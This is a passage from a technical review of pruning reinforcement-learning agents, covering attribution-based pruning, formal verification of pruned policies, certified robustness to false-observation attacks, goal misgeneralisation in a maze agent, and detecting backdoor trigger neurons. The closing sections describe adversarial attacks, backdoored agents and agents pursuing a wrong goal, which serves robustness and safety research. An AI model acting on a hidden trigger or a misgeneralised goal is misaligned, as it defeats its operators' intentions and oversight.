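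$$I = \sum_{s=0}^{S} \lVert \mu^s W\rVert \cdot \lVert \nabla_{\mu^s W} F\rVert, \qquad 0 < \mu < 1$$

The steps identify neurons whose weights could be reduced slightly without harm but not removed, which ordinary saliency can miss. The table shows accuracy after pruning, without fine-tuning.

| Criterion | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 42.4% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
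| Gradient | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight size × gradient | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
| Integrated version | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

At 75% pruning, ordinary saliency (weight size multiplied by the gradient) already achieves nearly all of the improvement. Attribution makes a large difference only at 90%, where the other criteria fall to chance for ten categories. Comparing attribution only with weight size would therefore credit it with gains that saliency can also achieve.

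Retraining after pruning narrows the gaps between criteria. Yeom and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned networks. A ResNet-50 that classified scenes, with 55% of its filters removed, reached 85.4% accuracy when pruned by LRP and 80.2% when pruned by weight size. A VGG-16 that classified small images, with 30% removed, reached 93.4% with either criterion. The Atari study also trained its networks after pruning, so any advantage LRP had there may have been small.

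Yeom and colleagues also pruned small networks trained to separate points on a plane. They removed 1,000 of 3,000 hidden neurons, and the boundary between the groups of points was preserved well whether they chose neurons by LRP or by weight size. But the two criteria led to very different choices. On one dataset, the first 250 neurons to prune under each criterion overlapped by only 0.2%, while two random sets of that size would overlap by about 8%. These networks evidently had many neurons to spare, so the result is little evidence of which criterion is better.

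Pruning by attribution doesn't always preserve more accuracy than pruning by weight size, even without retraining. In *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, Shukla and Tapas (2026) ranked the layers of networks that locate objects in pictures, using either an attribution score (activation times gradient) or weight size, and switched off the lowest-ranked 5%. Weight size preserved more accuracy in four of the five networks. Attribution did better only in RetinaNet, where it scored 0.151 and weight size 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shukla and Tapas still conclude that attribution gives better trade-offs between accuracy and speed. Most of the differences are too small to mean much, and ranking whole layers is cruder than ranking neurons.

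Other studies do not compare interpretation-guided pruning with ordinary heuristics. *Interpretability-Aware Pruning for Efficient Medical Image Analysis* (Malik, Seth and colleagues, 2025) compared pruning guided by three attribution methods on medical images. After 30% pruning, accuracy fell on average by about 2 percentage points with LRP, 3 to 4 with integrated gradients, and nearly 6 with DL-Backtrace. After 70% pruning, it fell by 37 to 40 points with all three. The results do not include pruning by weight size or random pruning, so they show which attribution method worked best but not whether attribution was worth using.

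*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text, by how much the model's loss on a task rises when the head is masked. At 10% to 20% sparsity, pruning by this score beat Wanda, a standard heuristic, in most settings. The score is an ablation result, though, so this success supports testing units more than interpreting them.

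*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that importance could not be localized to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single units cancel out. It also found that when units were scored and pruned by their effect on the final answer, reasoning accuracy collapsed, while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed. An agent's network may be too small to have the first problem, but it could easily have the second if an engineer scored neurons by their effect on one action value and checked the pruned agent only on a loose measure of performance.

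### Pruning as a way to interpret an agent

Some researchers reverse the procedure and prune an agent to find out what it relies on. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) describes VERINTER, a method that cuts connections in a policy network and then calculates exactly how the cut changes the probability of an unsafe event.

The calculation is a form of model checking, which requires a complete mathematical model of the environment with a finite number of states. Once the agent's action in every state is fixed, only chance determines what happens next. Let $x_s$ be the probability that the agent eventually collides with something, starting from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is a collision and 0 if no collision is reachable from $s$. For every other state,

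$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,x_{s'}.$$

A program called Storm solves these equations together. VERINTER builds only the states that the agent can reach, which keeps the problem smaller. It repeats the process after pruning because the pruned agent may reach different states.

Exact probabilities are useful for judging the effects of pruning. If pruning introduced a crash that happens once in 10,000 runs, an engineer who tested the agent on 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. Model checking would find the crash if the model of the environment is right.

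Gross and Spieker took deep Q-network agents for five small tasks and removed one input at a time by setting all its outgoing weights to zero.

| Task | Safety measure | Input removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | No collision in 100 steps | x | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Freeway | Crosses the road | px_0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Taxi | Completes two jobs | Passenger's x-coordinate | 1 | 1 |
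| Stock Market | No bankruptcy | Selling price | 1 | 1 |
| Crazy Climber | No fall | px_1 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for Crazy Climber are presumably the probability of a fall, since this agent avoids falling, according to the text. Only the Avoidance agent got much worse. Part of its decline may come from the method. If zero is also a real position, an agent whose x input is always zero loses information and also receives a false reading at every other position.

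These results help test whether an input's meaning predicts the harm from removing it, because that meaning is known in advance. Removing the passenger's x-coordinate had no effect on whether the taxi agent completed two jobs, although someone asked beforehand would probably have said it needed the passenger's location. Perhaps the other inputs were enough to find the passenger. A trading agent can avoid bankruptcy without trading well, or at all, so it may not need the selling price for that, however essential the price sounds. To predict the harm in either case, an engineer who knew exactly what a unit encoded would also have needed to know what other information the agent had and which kind of failure the safety measure counted.

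Gross and Spieker also pruned weights in the first layer of the Taxi agent. They could remove more connections before safety suffered when they pruned the smallest weights first than when they pruned at random. Weight size was again a useful heuristic, but they did not compare it with a criterion based on interpretation.

### An optimal policy with a hidden dependence

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the same approach to a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. COOL-MC is the model-checking tool that VERINTER extends. The environment summarises about 17,000 intensive-care patient records as 716 clinical states, each described by 47 numbers. In each state the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

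Model checking showed that the survival probability in this environment is 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst. Gross trained a network to copy an optimal policy and then improved it with PPO, while a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal action. The resulting policy also reached 0.8751, so measuring survival alone would not have revealed any problem with it.

Gross then removed each input in turn and recalculated survival. Survival dropped most when Gross removed the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. In a separate test, Gross shuffled the values of each input and checked how often the policy's choice changed. The previous fluid dose ranked as the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a strategy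 that could fail wherever doses and conditions are related differently.

This is a useful warning, but the conclusion that the policy relies "almost entirely" on past doses is probably too strong. Many of the 47 inputs, such as blood pressure, organ function and overall severity, overlap, so removing them one at a time may understate how much the policy needs them. The previous dose could look dominant partly because no other input can replace it. Removing all the inputs that describe the patient's condition at once would test this.

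The study also shows why pruning and hardening can conflict. Pruning for size should keep the previous dose as an input, because removing it causes the most deaths in the model. It is also the input that someone worried about robustness would most want the policy to rely on less. Deleting it would not safely reduce that reliance, and Gross proposes retraining instead.

### Restoring the weights that safety depends on

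Interpretation could also help after pruning, by showing which weights to put back. Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safety Aware Neural Pruning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start with a heuristic that sets the least active weights to zero. They choose the largest cut that keeps the average reward over 100 runs above a threshold, then search for starting conditions in which the pruned agent breaks a safety rule.

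For each failure they trace the run backwards to the last state from which the original agent could still have recovered. They measure the difference between the two agents' actions in these recovery states:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\pi_{\text{pruned}}(s_i) - \pi_{\text{original}}(s_i)\right)^2$$

The gradient of $L$ shows which weights, if restored, would most help correct the pruned agent's actions. The method restores those weights from the original network, then restores more until the failures it found no longer occur.

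On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the network still passed the reward test after 95% of its weights were pruned, but the search found 37 safety failures. Correcting them lowered the share of pruned weights only slightly, to 94.6%. The final share was much lower for Lunar Lander (39.5%) and a two-legged walking robot (42.4%).

The Cartpole result suggests that a few weights can greatly affect safety while hardly affecting the average reward. The method identifies these weights from the states where the agent fails, without describing what any neuron encodes. Neuron labels might still help explain why those weights matter, or point to similar failures that the search missed. Gangopadhyay and colleagues didn't compare their choice of weights with restoring the same number chosen at random or by size, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributed. They also corrected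 only the failures found in testing, and left a formal proof of safety to future work.

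## Does pruning by itself make an agent more robust?

Pruning can leave an agent with failures that don't show up in its average reward, as it did on Cartpole. It might also protect the agent from false sensor readings, since a network with fewer connections has fewer paths through which a false reading can change the action.

### What the adversary can do

In an observation attack, the agent acts on a false state $\nu(s)$, which the adversary picks from a set $B(s)$ of states close to the true one. For the simulated robots discussed below, no rescaled sensor reading may be off by more than $\varepsilon$:

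$$B(s) = \{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every reading } i\}$$

Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the agent's expected return from state $s$ without an attack, and $\tilde V^\pi(s)$ its expected return from $s$ against the worst possible adversary. The agent is robust when the gap $V^\pi(s) - \tilde V^\pi(s)$ is small.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that finding the worst adversary is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. If the agent no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary's action is the false state it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An attacker can therefore train an adversary without access to the agent's weights.

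Some of an agent's weakness may have nothing to do with its network. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that crosses a grid using a table of the best move for each square. It has no weights to prune, but an adversary that misreports the agent's position by one square can repeatedly lead it into a trap. In a three-state example from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing under one, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores what it observes.

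### From the size of the weights to a certificate

Pedley and colleagues build their certificate on an earlier theorem from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, which links the loss to how much a false reading can change the agent's choice of action:

$$\max_s\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\} \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

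$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value of the reward for a single step. The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The next step goes from action probabilities to the network's output. The robots' policy networks output an average action $\mu(s)$, to which the agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Two such distributions differ by at most

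$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le c\,\lVert\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\rVert, \qquad c=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

For an agent that chooses from a list of actions, the same inequality holds for the scores behind its choice, with $c = 1/4$.

A layer with weight matrix $W$ can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most a factor called the spectral norm of $W$. The usual activation functions don't stretch differences, so a change in the network's input can move its output by at most the size of that change times the product of the layers' spectral norms.

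Removing a weight can raise a spectral norm, however. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, but replacing the −1 with 0 raises it to 1.62. Pedley and colleagues therefore use larger numbers that pruning can't raise. The main one is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which falls from 2 to 1.73 in the same example. They also allow a second norm with the same property, and use whichever is smaller in each layer. Leaving that refinement out, the certificate is

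$$\max_s\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\} \le \alpha\, c\,\tilde L_\theta\,\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde L_\theta=\prod_{\ell}\lVert W_\ell\rVert_F,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the false change.

Setting a weight to zero removes a term from a sum of squares, so it can't raise $\tilde L_\theta$. Deleting a neuron sets several weights to zero, so the theorem covers that too. The theorem holds only while the remaining weights stay fixed, because further training can enlarge them.

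The proof holds whichever weights the engineer removes, so pruning by concept label, by weight size or at random will either improve the certificate or leave it unchanged. A better certificate after label-guided pruning is therefore not evidence that the labels helped.

### A tighter bound on a more fragile network

The abstract of Pedley and colleagues' paper goes further than the theorem and states that "pruning never makes the policy less robust". The theorem limits how large the loss could be, but the actual loss can grow while its upper limit falls. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show this:

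$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(3x)-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$$

The network $\mathrm{relu}(3x) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 3 − 2 = 1 for positive $x$. The incoming weights are 3 and 1 and the outgoing weights are 1 and −2, so the product of the Frobenius norms is $\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{5}$, or 7.07. Deleting the second neuron leaves $\mathrm{relu}(3x)$, which has a slope of 3 for positive $x$ and a product of 3. A false reading that shifts $x$ by 0.1 could move the original output by at most 0.1, but it can move the pruned output by 0.3. The product of the norms times the shift gives an upper bound on this movement. Both bounds are correct, but pruning lowers the bound from 0.71 to 0.3 while making the network three times as sensitive.

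Concept labels would not have prevented this mistake. Both neurons are active exactly when $x$ is positive, so they would get the same label with a perfect Jaccard similarity, and the neuron that dampens the output would look redundant.

At the opposite extreme, deleting every weight brings the certificate to zero but leaves a useless network. Trained agents can also lose little under attack while being nearly useless. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* describes a PPO agent that learned to control Hopper, a one-legged robot, while under attack at every training step. It scored 6.1 without an attack and 3.6 under the strongest one tested. An ordinary PPO agent lost far more, falling from 3,168 to 733, but still scored higher in both conditions.

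The certificate is also too loose to guarantee anything about the agents in the experiments. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, which makes $\alpha$ about 19,800 $R_{\max}$ and $c$ about 4, so the certified loss is roughly 79,000 $R_{\max}$ times $\tilde L_\theta\varepsilon$. But with this discount factor every return lies between −100 $R_{\max}$ and 100 $R_{\max}$, so no loss can exceed 200 $R_{\max}$. The certificate therefore adds information only if $\tilde L_\theta\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0025.

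Hopper has 11 sensor readings, and the attacks shift each by up to 0.075, so the overall change can reach 0.25. The network's $\tilde L_\theta$ would have to be about 0.01, which means its output would move by at most 0.01 when the whole state moved by 1. That is a tenth of the noise the agent adds to its own actions. The 256-by-256 hidden layer starts training as a scaled orthogonal matrix. Without scaling, that matrix has a Frobenius norm of 16, even though it doesn't stretch differences between inputs at all.

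Pedley and colleagues give a sharper bound on the agent's sensitivity, based on how steeply the output changes around each state. They don't have a proof that pruning always lowers this bound.

### The cost of removing weights

An engineer cares about the return under attack, which depends on the agent's skill as well as its sensitivity. Pedley and colleagues therefore bound the regret under attack, meaning how far the pruned agent falls short of some reference policy $\bar\pi$. Let $J$ be the average clean return over starting states and $\tilde J$ the average under the worst attack. Let $\theta$ be the weights before pruning and $\theta'$ the weights after. The regret splits into three differences:

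$$J(\bar\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\theta'}) = \big[J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi_\theta)\big]+\big[J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\theta'})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{\theta'})-\tilde J(\pi_{\theta'})\big]$$

The opening difference is the unpruned agent's own shortfall. Bounding the other two gives

$$J(\bar\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\theta'}) \le \big[J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi_\theta)\big]+\alpha c\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{par}}\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert+\alpha c\,\tilde L_{\theta'}\,\varepsilon.$$

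The middle term is the skill the agent may lose through pruning. It is the size of the change in the weights, $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$, times $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{par}}$, a measure of how strongly the output reacts to such changes between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. The last term is the certificate for the pruned agent. Pruning lowers the last term and raises the middle one, so Pedley and colleagues expect the best results at an intermediate sparsity.

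The two terms also favour opposite choices of weights. Suppose the weights in each of three layers follow a bell curve, and an engineer removes half the weights in each layer.

| Weights removed | Fall in the product of Frobenius norms | $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ as a share of the original weights' size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest half | 10% | 27% |
| Random half | 65% | 71% |
| Largest half | 98% | 96% |

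Removing the largest weights tightens the robustness certificate most, but the agent often needs those weights. Its skill is better preserved when the smallest weights are removed, though this barely tightens the certificate. Choosing which weights to remove only to improve the certificate would probably ruin the agent.

### Pruned agents under attack

Pedley and colleagues tested these ideas with PPO on three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, using five random seeds. The policy and value networks each had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Pruning began after the first quarter of training and followed a cubic schedule, like the gradual pruning of Atari agents. They compared no pruning with removing weights at random, by size or by gradient saliency. They also tested pruning by size with a straight-through estimator (STE), which lets removed weights keep receiving updates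 so that they can return.

They report results for four attacks:

- Random noise picks any false state in $B(s)$.
- The value-guided attack looks for the false state with the lowest value estimate.
- Maximal action difference (MAD) looks for the false state that changes the agent's action probabilities most.
- Robust Sarsa (RS) first learns its own estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for the agent, then looks for the false state that triggers the worst action in the true one.

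The unpruned baseline was already hardened, because its training penalised it for acting differently in nearby states. According to the paper's text, the best sparsities were 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, and the return under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times the baseline's. The paper's appendix gives figures for each strategy. The table shows the average return under attack as a multiple of the baseline's, with the chosen sparsity in brackets.

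| Pruning criterion | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1.26 (30%) | 1.24 (70%) | 1.23 (90%) |
| Weight size with STE | 1.22 (90%) | 0.90 (70%) | 1.28 (50%) |
| Gradient saliency | 1.28 (85%) | 1.13 (30%) | 1.26 (85%) |
| Random | 1.33 (90%) | 1.37 (30%) | 1.35 (85%) |

Eleven of the twelve averages are above 1, which is some evidence that pruning during training helped. But only four of the twelve sparsities fall within the ranges given in the text. Against the most damaging attack alone, the multiples ranged from 0.81 to 1.66, and two of the four strategies did worse than the baseline on Walker2d.

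Random pruning has the highest average attacked return on all three robots, and saliency beats weight size on HalfCheetah. Yet Pedley and colleagues describe weight size as the steadiest criterion and random pruning as the least reliable, and they report that saliency broke down in the harder tasks. These findings may be compatible, because the text describes results across all sparsities, while the table gives only the results at each criterion's best sparsity. Random pruning kept between 90% and 129% of the baseline's clean return at its best sparsities but often destroyed it at others. The experiment provides no evidence that choosing weights carefully produces a more robust agent than pruning at random and then picking a good sparsity.

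Choosing the sparsity after seeing the results probably exaggerates the gains. The appendix mentions seven sparsities between 30% and 98%, and for each criterion the researchers reported the one with the best combination of clean and attacked return. If pruning had no effect and the results at each sparsity varied by chance with a standard deviation of 15%, the best of seven independent results would still average about 20% above the baseline. An engineer could avoid this bias by choosing the sparsity using some training runs and measuring the gain on others.

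The results for the worst seeds are less encouraging. Averaged over the attacks, the lowest-scoring seed beat the baseline in only three of the twelve combinations of robot and criterion. On Walker2d, it reached 0.53 of the baseline with weight-size pruning and only 0.22 with STE. Pedley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that lucky seeds do not explain the gains. The baseline may be an average over seeds, which would make this a harsh test, but the results don't show that an engineer could count on a gain from a single training run.

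Pruning helped most against MAD and RS, raising Hopper scores by several hundred points at 40–60% sparsity. The gains against the value-guided attack were smaller and less consistent. Pedley and colleagues suggest that pruning reduces a network's overall sensitivity but leaves weaknesses to specific inputs. A simpler explanation is that the value-guided attack does little damage, so a defence has little to recover. The attack looks for a false state that seems bad, but that state need not make the agent act badly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* explains this flaw and describes a hardened Hopper agent that scored 3,666 under such an attack and 3,523 without one. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) also ranks random and value-guided attacks below MAD.

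### Stronger attacks and robust training

All four attacks are weaker than an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RS could stop a robot from moving, while a learned adversary made it move backwards and collect a large negative return. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that a PPO agent trained for robustness scored 4,323 on Walker2d without an attack and 4,097 under RS, but only 281 against the strongest learned adversary. The same agent scored about 4,000 against two other learned adversaries, so testing with a poorly trained adversary can greatly overstate an agent's robustness.

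Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared several kinds of robust training on the same robots with the same attack sizes. They used similar versions of the four attacks and added two learned adversaries. SA-PPO is PPO with the penalty that Pedley and colleagues' baseline used. BAR-PPO also trains on false states, choosing those that change the agent's actions most instead of those that reduce its return most. The paper found that training on the latter tended to trap agents in robust but low-scoring policies. Each cell below gives the lowest return across the four attacks, then across all six.

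| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 756 / 79 | 1,407 / 1,286 | 1,340 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 1,062 / 336 | 2,775 / 997 | 4,646 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 918 / −213 | 2,727 / 1,443 | 4,265 / 3,181 |

BAR-PPO's lowest return across the four attacks is 0.95 times SA-PPO's on Hopper, 1.67 times on Walker2d and 1.56 times on HalfCheetah. Pruning's best results are at least as good, except on Walker2d. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in training length and in how the researchers chose which results to report, but it suggests that pruning is worth testing properly alongside robust training.

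That test would need learned adversaries, which cut SA-PPO's lowest return on Walker2d from 2,775 to 997. Pedley and colleagues report no results for pruned agents under such attacks, but they found that pruning helped on Hopper both with and without SA-PPO's penalty, and that adding the penalty to a pruned agent brought only modest further gains.

Pruning is not yet a standard defence. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 17 robust training methods, none of which works by pruning. The method that performed best on false observations combined a learned adversary with SA-PPO's penalty.

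### Evidence from classifiers, including whole channels

Pedley and colleagues removed only individual weights and left the pruning of neurons, channels and layers to future work. Their results therefore don't show whether an agent becomes more or less robust when whole neurons are deleted, as they would be in pruning based on neuron labels. Luan and colleagues pruned agents by LRP, but they varied the training and not the pruning, so their results don't show this either.

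In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) found that removing whole filters or layers made image classifiers more robust to several attacks, even when the classifiers had been trained only on ordinary images.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, show how far certified and measured robustness can differ. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image can alter the classifier's answer. They compared a classifier trained on attacked images with a pruned version that kept 35% of its channels.

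| | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 82.4% | 56.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 68.6% | 49.6% |
| Verified accuracy | 1.5% | 26.0% |
| Verification time per image | 278 s | 72 s |

The share of images that the classifier gets right under every possible small change lies between its verified accuracy and its accuracy under any one attack. That share was between 1.5% and 68.6% for the original network and between 26.0% and 49.6% for the pruned one. Pruning narrowed the range, but the two ranges overlap, so we can't tell whether the true share rose or fell. The verifier had 300 seconds per image, so it probably ran out of time on most images with the original network. Much of the rise in verified accuracy may come from the smaller network being easier to analyse.

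Pruning looked better when the classifiers were trained specifically to pass verification. Removing 87% of the weights, smallest first, raised verified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%. Random pruning did so badly on clean images that the researchers left it out of their main results. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the robots' returns under attack.

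*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveys 26 methods for pruning classifiers while preserving their robustness. Nearly all also train on attacked images, so few researchers rely on pruning alone. Only nine had been tested against AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and the survey warns that weaker tests overestimate robustness.

The most common criterion in the survey scores each weight or filter by its importance for robustness, for example by its saliency for the loss on attacked images. An engineer could do the same for an agent by measuring saliency on falsified states, without labelling anything. Another surveyed method, FSRP, comes closer to interpretation because it chooses filters by what they respond to. It measures how much fine, high-frequency detail their outputs contain, on the theory that attacks mostly exploit such detail. This still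 doesn't require describing in words what a filter responds to.

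## Can editing identified units correct a wrong goal or remove a hidden trigger?

Pruning by weight size or at random works the same way whatever the agent's fault. Interpreting neurons should help more when a few identifiable units cause the fault, because an engineer could then change only those units. Goal misgeneralisation and backdoors look like promising cases because an agent that pursues the wrong goal might represent that goal in particular channels, and a backdoored agent might have neurons that respond only to the trigger.

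### Steering an agent in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The network takes an image of the maze as input and has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 block of squares. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes reaches it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

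The researchers ran the agent in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. A simple statistical model using only the cheese's distances from the corner and from the fork predicted the outcome in 82% of mazes. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that works as a rough map of the maze. When they moved the cheese around, the positive activations in 11 of the channels followed it.

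To check these labels, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from another maze. Jiang and colleagues had not changed the lander's neurons alone in this way. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should affect the agent's move only when the cheese is in different places in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

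They also repeated the swap with 11 other channels chosen at random. The table shows the average change in the agent's move probabilities across every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a clear difference only for the cheese channels, which supports the label. But replacing those channels had about 70% of its full effect even when the cheese hadn't moved. They probably carry other information too, which deleting them would also remove.

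Next, the researchers tried to redirect the agent. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, as if there were cheese at that position. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, made each square the target in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $n$ moves that lead straight there:

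$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_i|s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13×13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. These are not success rates. If $P$ is 0.647 for a square ten moves away, the chance that the agent goes straight there is $0.647^{10}$, or 1.3%, though it might still arrive after a detour.

The control was also incomplete. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target, and real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels. More importantly for pruning, these channels serve the intended goal. The researchers didn't identify similar channels for the corner, so they had no unit to delete for the wrong goal, and deleting the cheese channels would probably have made the problem worse.

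### Did the edits make the agent more robust?

Another set of edits in the same paper comes closer to testing a repair. The researchers recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze with the cheese and without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. They made a corner vector similarly, by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the top-right corner. They then added or subtracted these vectors as the agent chose its moves, and measured the effect in 100 mazes.

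| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | The agent seeks the cheese much less |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on seeking the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | The agent seeks the corner more |
| Subtract the corner vector | No reduction in seeking the corner |

To correct the wrong goal, an engineer would want to make the cheese attract the agent more or the corner attract it less, but neither edit worked. The two edits that did work pushed the agent further towards the wrong goal.

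The maze experiments therefore show that edits can steer the agent, but not that they make it more robust. To show that, the edited agent would have to reach the cheese in more than 71% of new mazes. Setting an activation to +5.5 at the cheese's real position might achieve this, but someone would have to supply the cheese's location in every maze. Similarly, a cheese vector from one maze seems to work in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze.

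Deliberately damaging an agent can be a sharper test of an interpretation. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, edited a CoinRun agent so that it no longer saw chosen hazards. If the interpretation is right, the agent should fail more often at the hazard it can't see and handle the others as well as before. If the edit damaged something the agent needs for playing in general, failures of every kind would rise. This directly tests whether a unit's description lets a reader predict the harm of removing it. But because the edit makes the agent worse on purpose, it can't show that interpreting the network makes an agent more robust.

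### Training the wrong goal away

Retraining can correct a wrong goal without anyone looking inside the network. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) start by explaining that a wrong goal survives ordinary training because the levels where it leads to bad behaviour are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of them, so it loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops when the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, this agent passes. With $\alpha$ at 1%, it could come within 0.01 of the best average in training and still fail on every level where the goals conflict.

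Their remedy uses regret, here measured against the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training lets an adversary choose the mix $\Lambda$ that makes the agent's average regret as large as possible, and looks for the policy that minimises it:

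$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner until the agent learns to follow it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for this objective loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels from the same space. The proof is simple when the agent can see the whole level, because a policy can then play every level perfectly and have no regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

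Real training only approximates this. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly drawn levels, but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can create levels where the goals conflict, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

In the maze study, Mini and colleagues found their channels by moving the cheese, and an engineer who can do that can also train the agent on mazes with the cheese moved. Training on a few levels with the coin moved had already helped the CoinRun agent a great deal. Editing units would have a clearer advantage if an engineer could watch the agent in new situations but could not retrain it, for example because nobody could supply a reliable reward there.

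### Neurons that react to a trigger

With a backdoor, the defender usually doesn't know which situations to train on, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The agent's activations might still reveal the trigger. Vyas and colleagues tested this on their PPO-trained agent with the lava-cross trigger in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. They recorded the activations of the 256 neurons in its policy network for 3,219 observations from episodes with the trigger and 3,682 from episodes in which the goal was visible.

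They compared the two sets with a Mann-Whitney test, one neuron at a time. Let $x_i$ be the neuron's activations with the trigger and $y_j$ its activations with the goal. The test asks how often a trigger activation is the higher one when every $x_i$ is paired with every $y_j$:

$$\frac{U}{nm} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[x_i > y_j]$$

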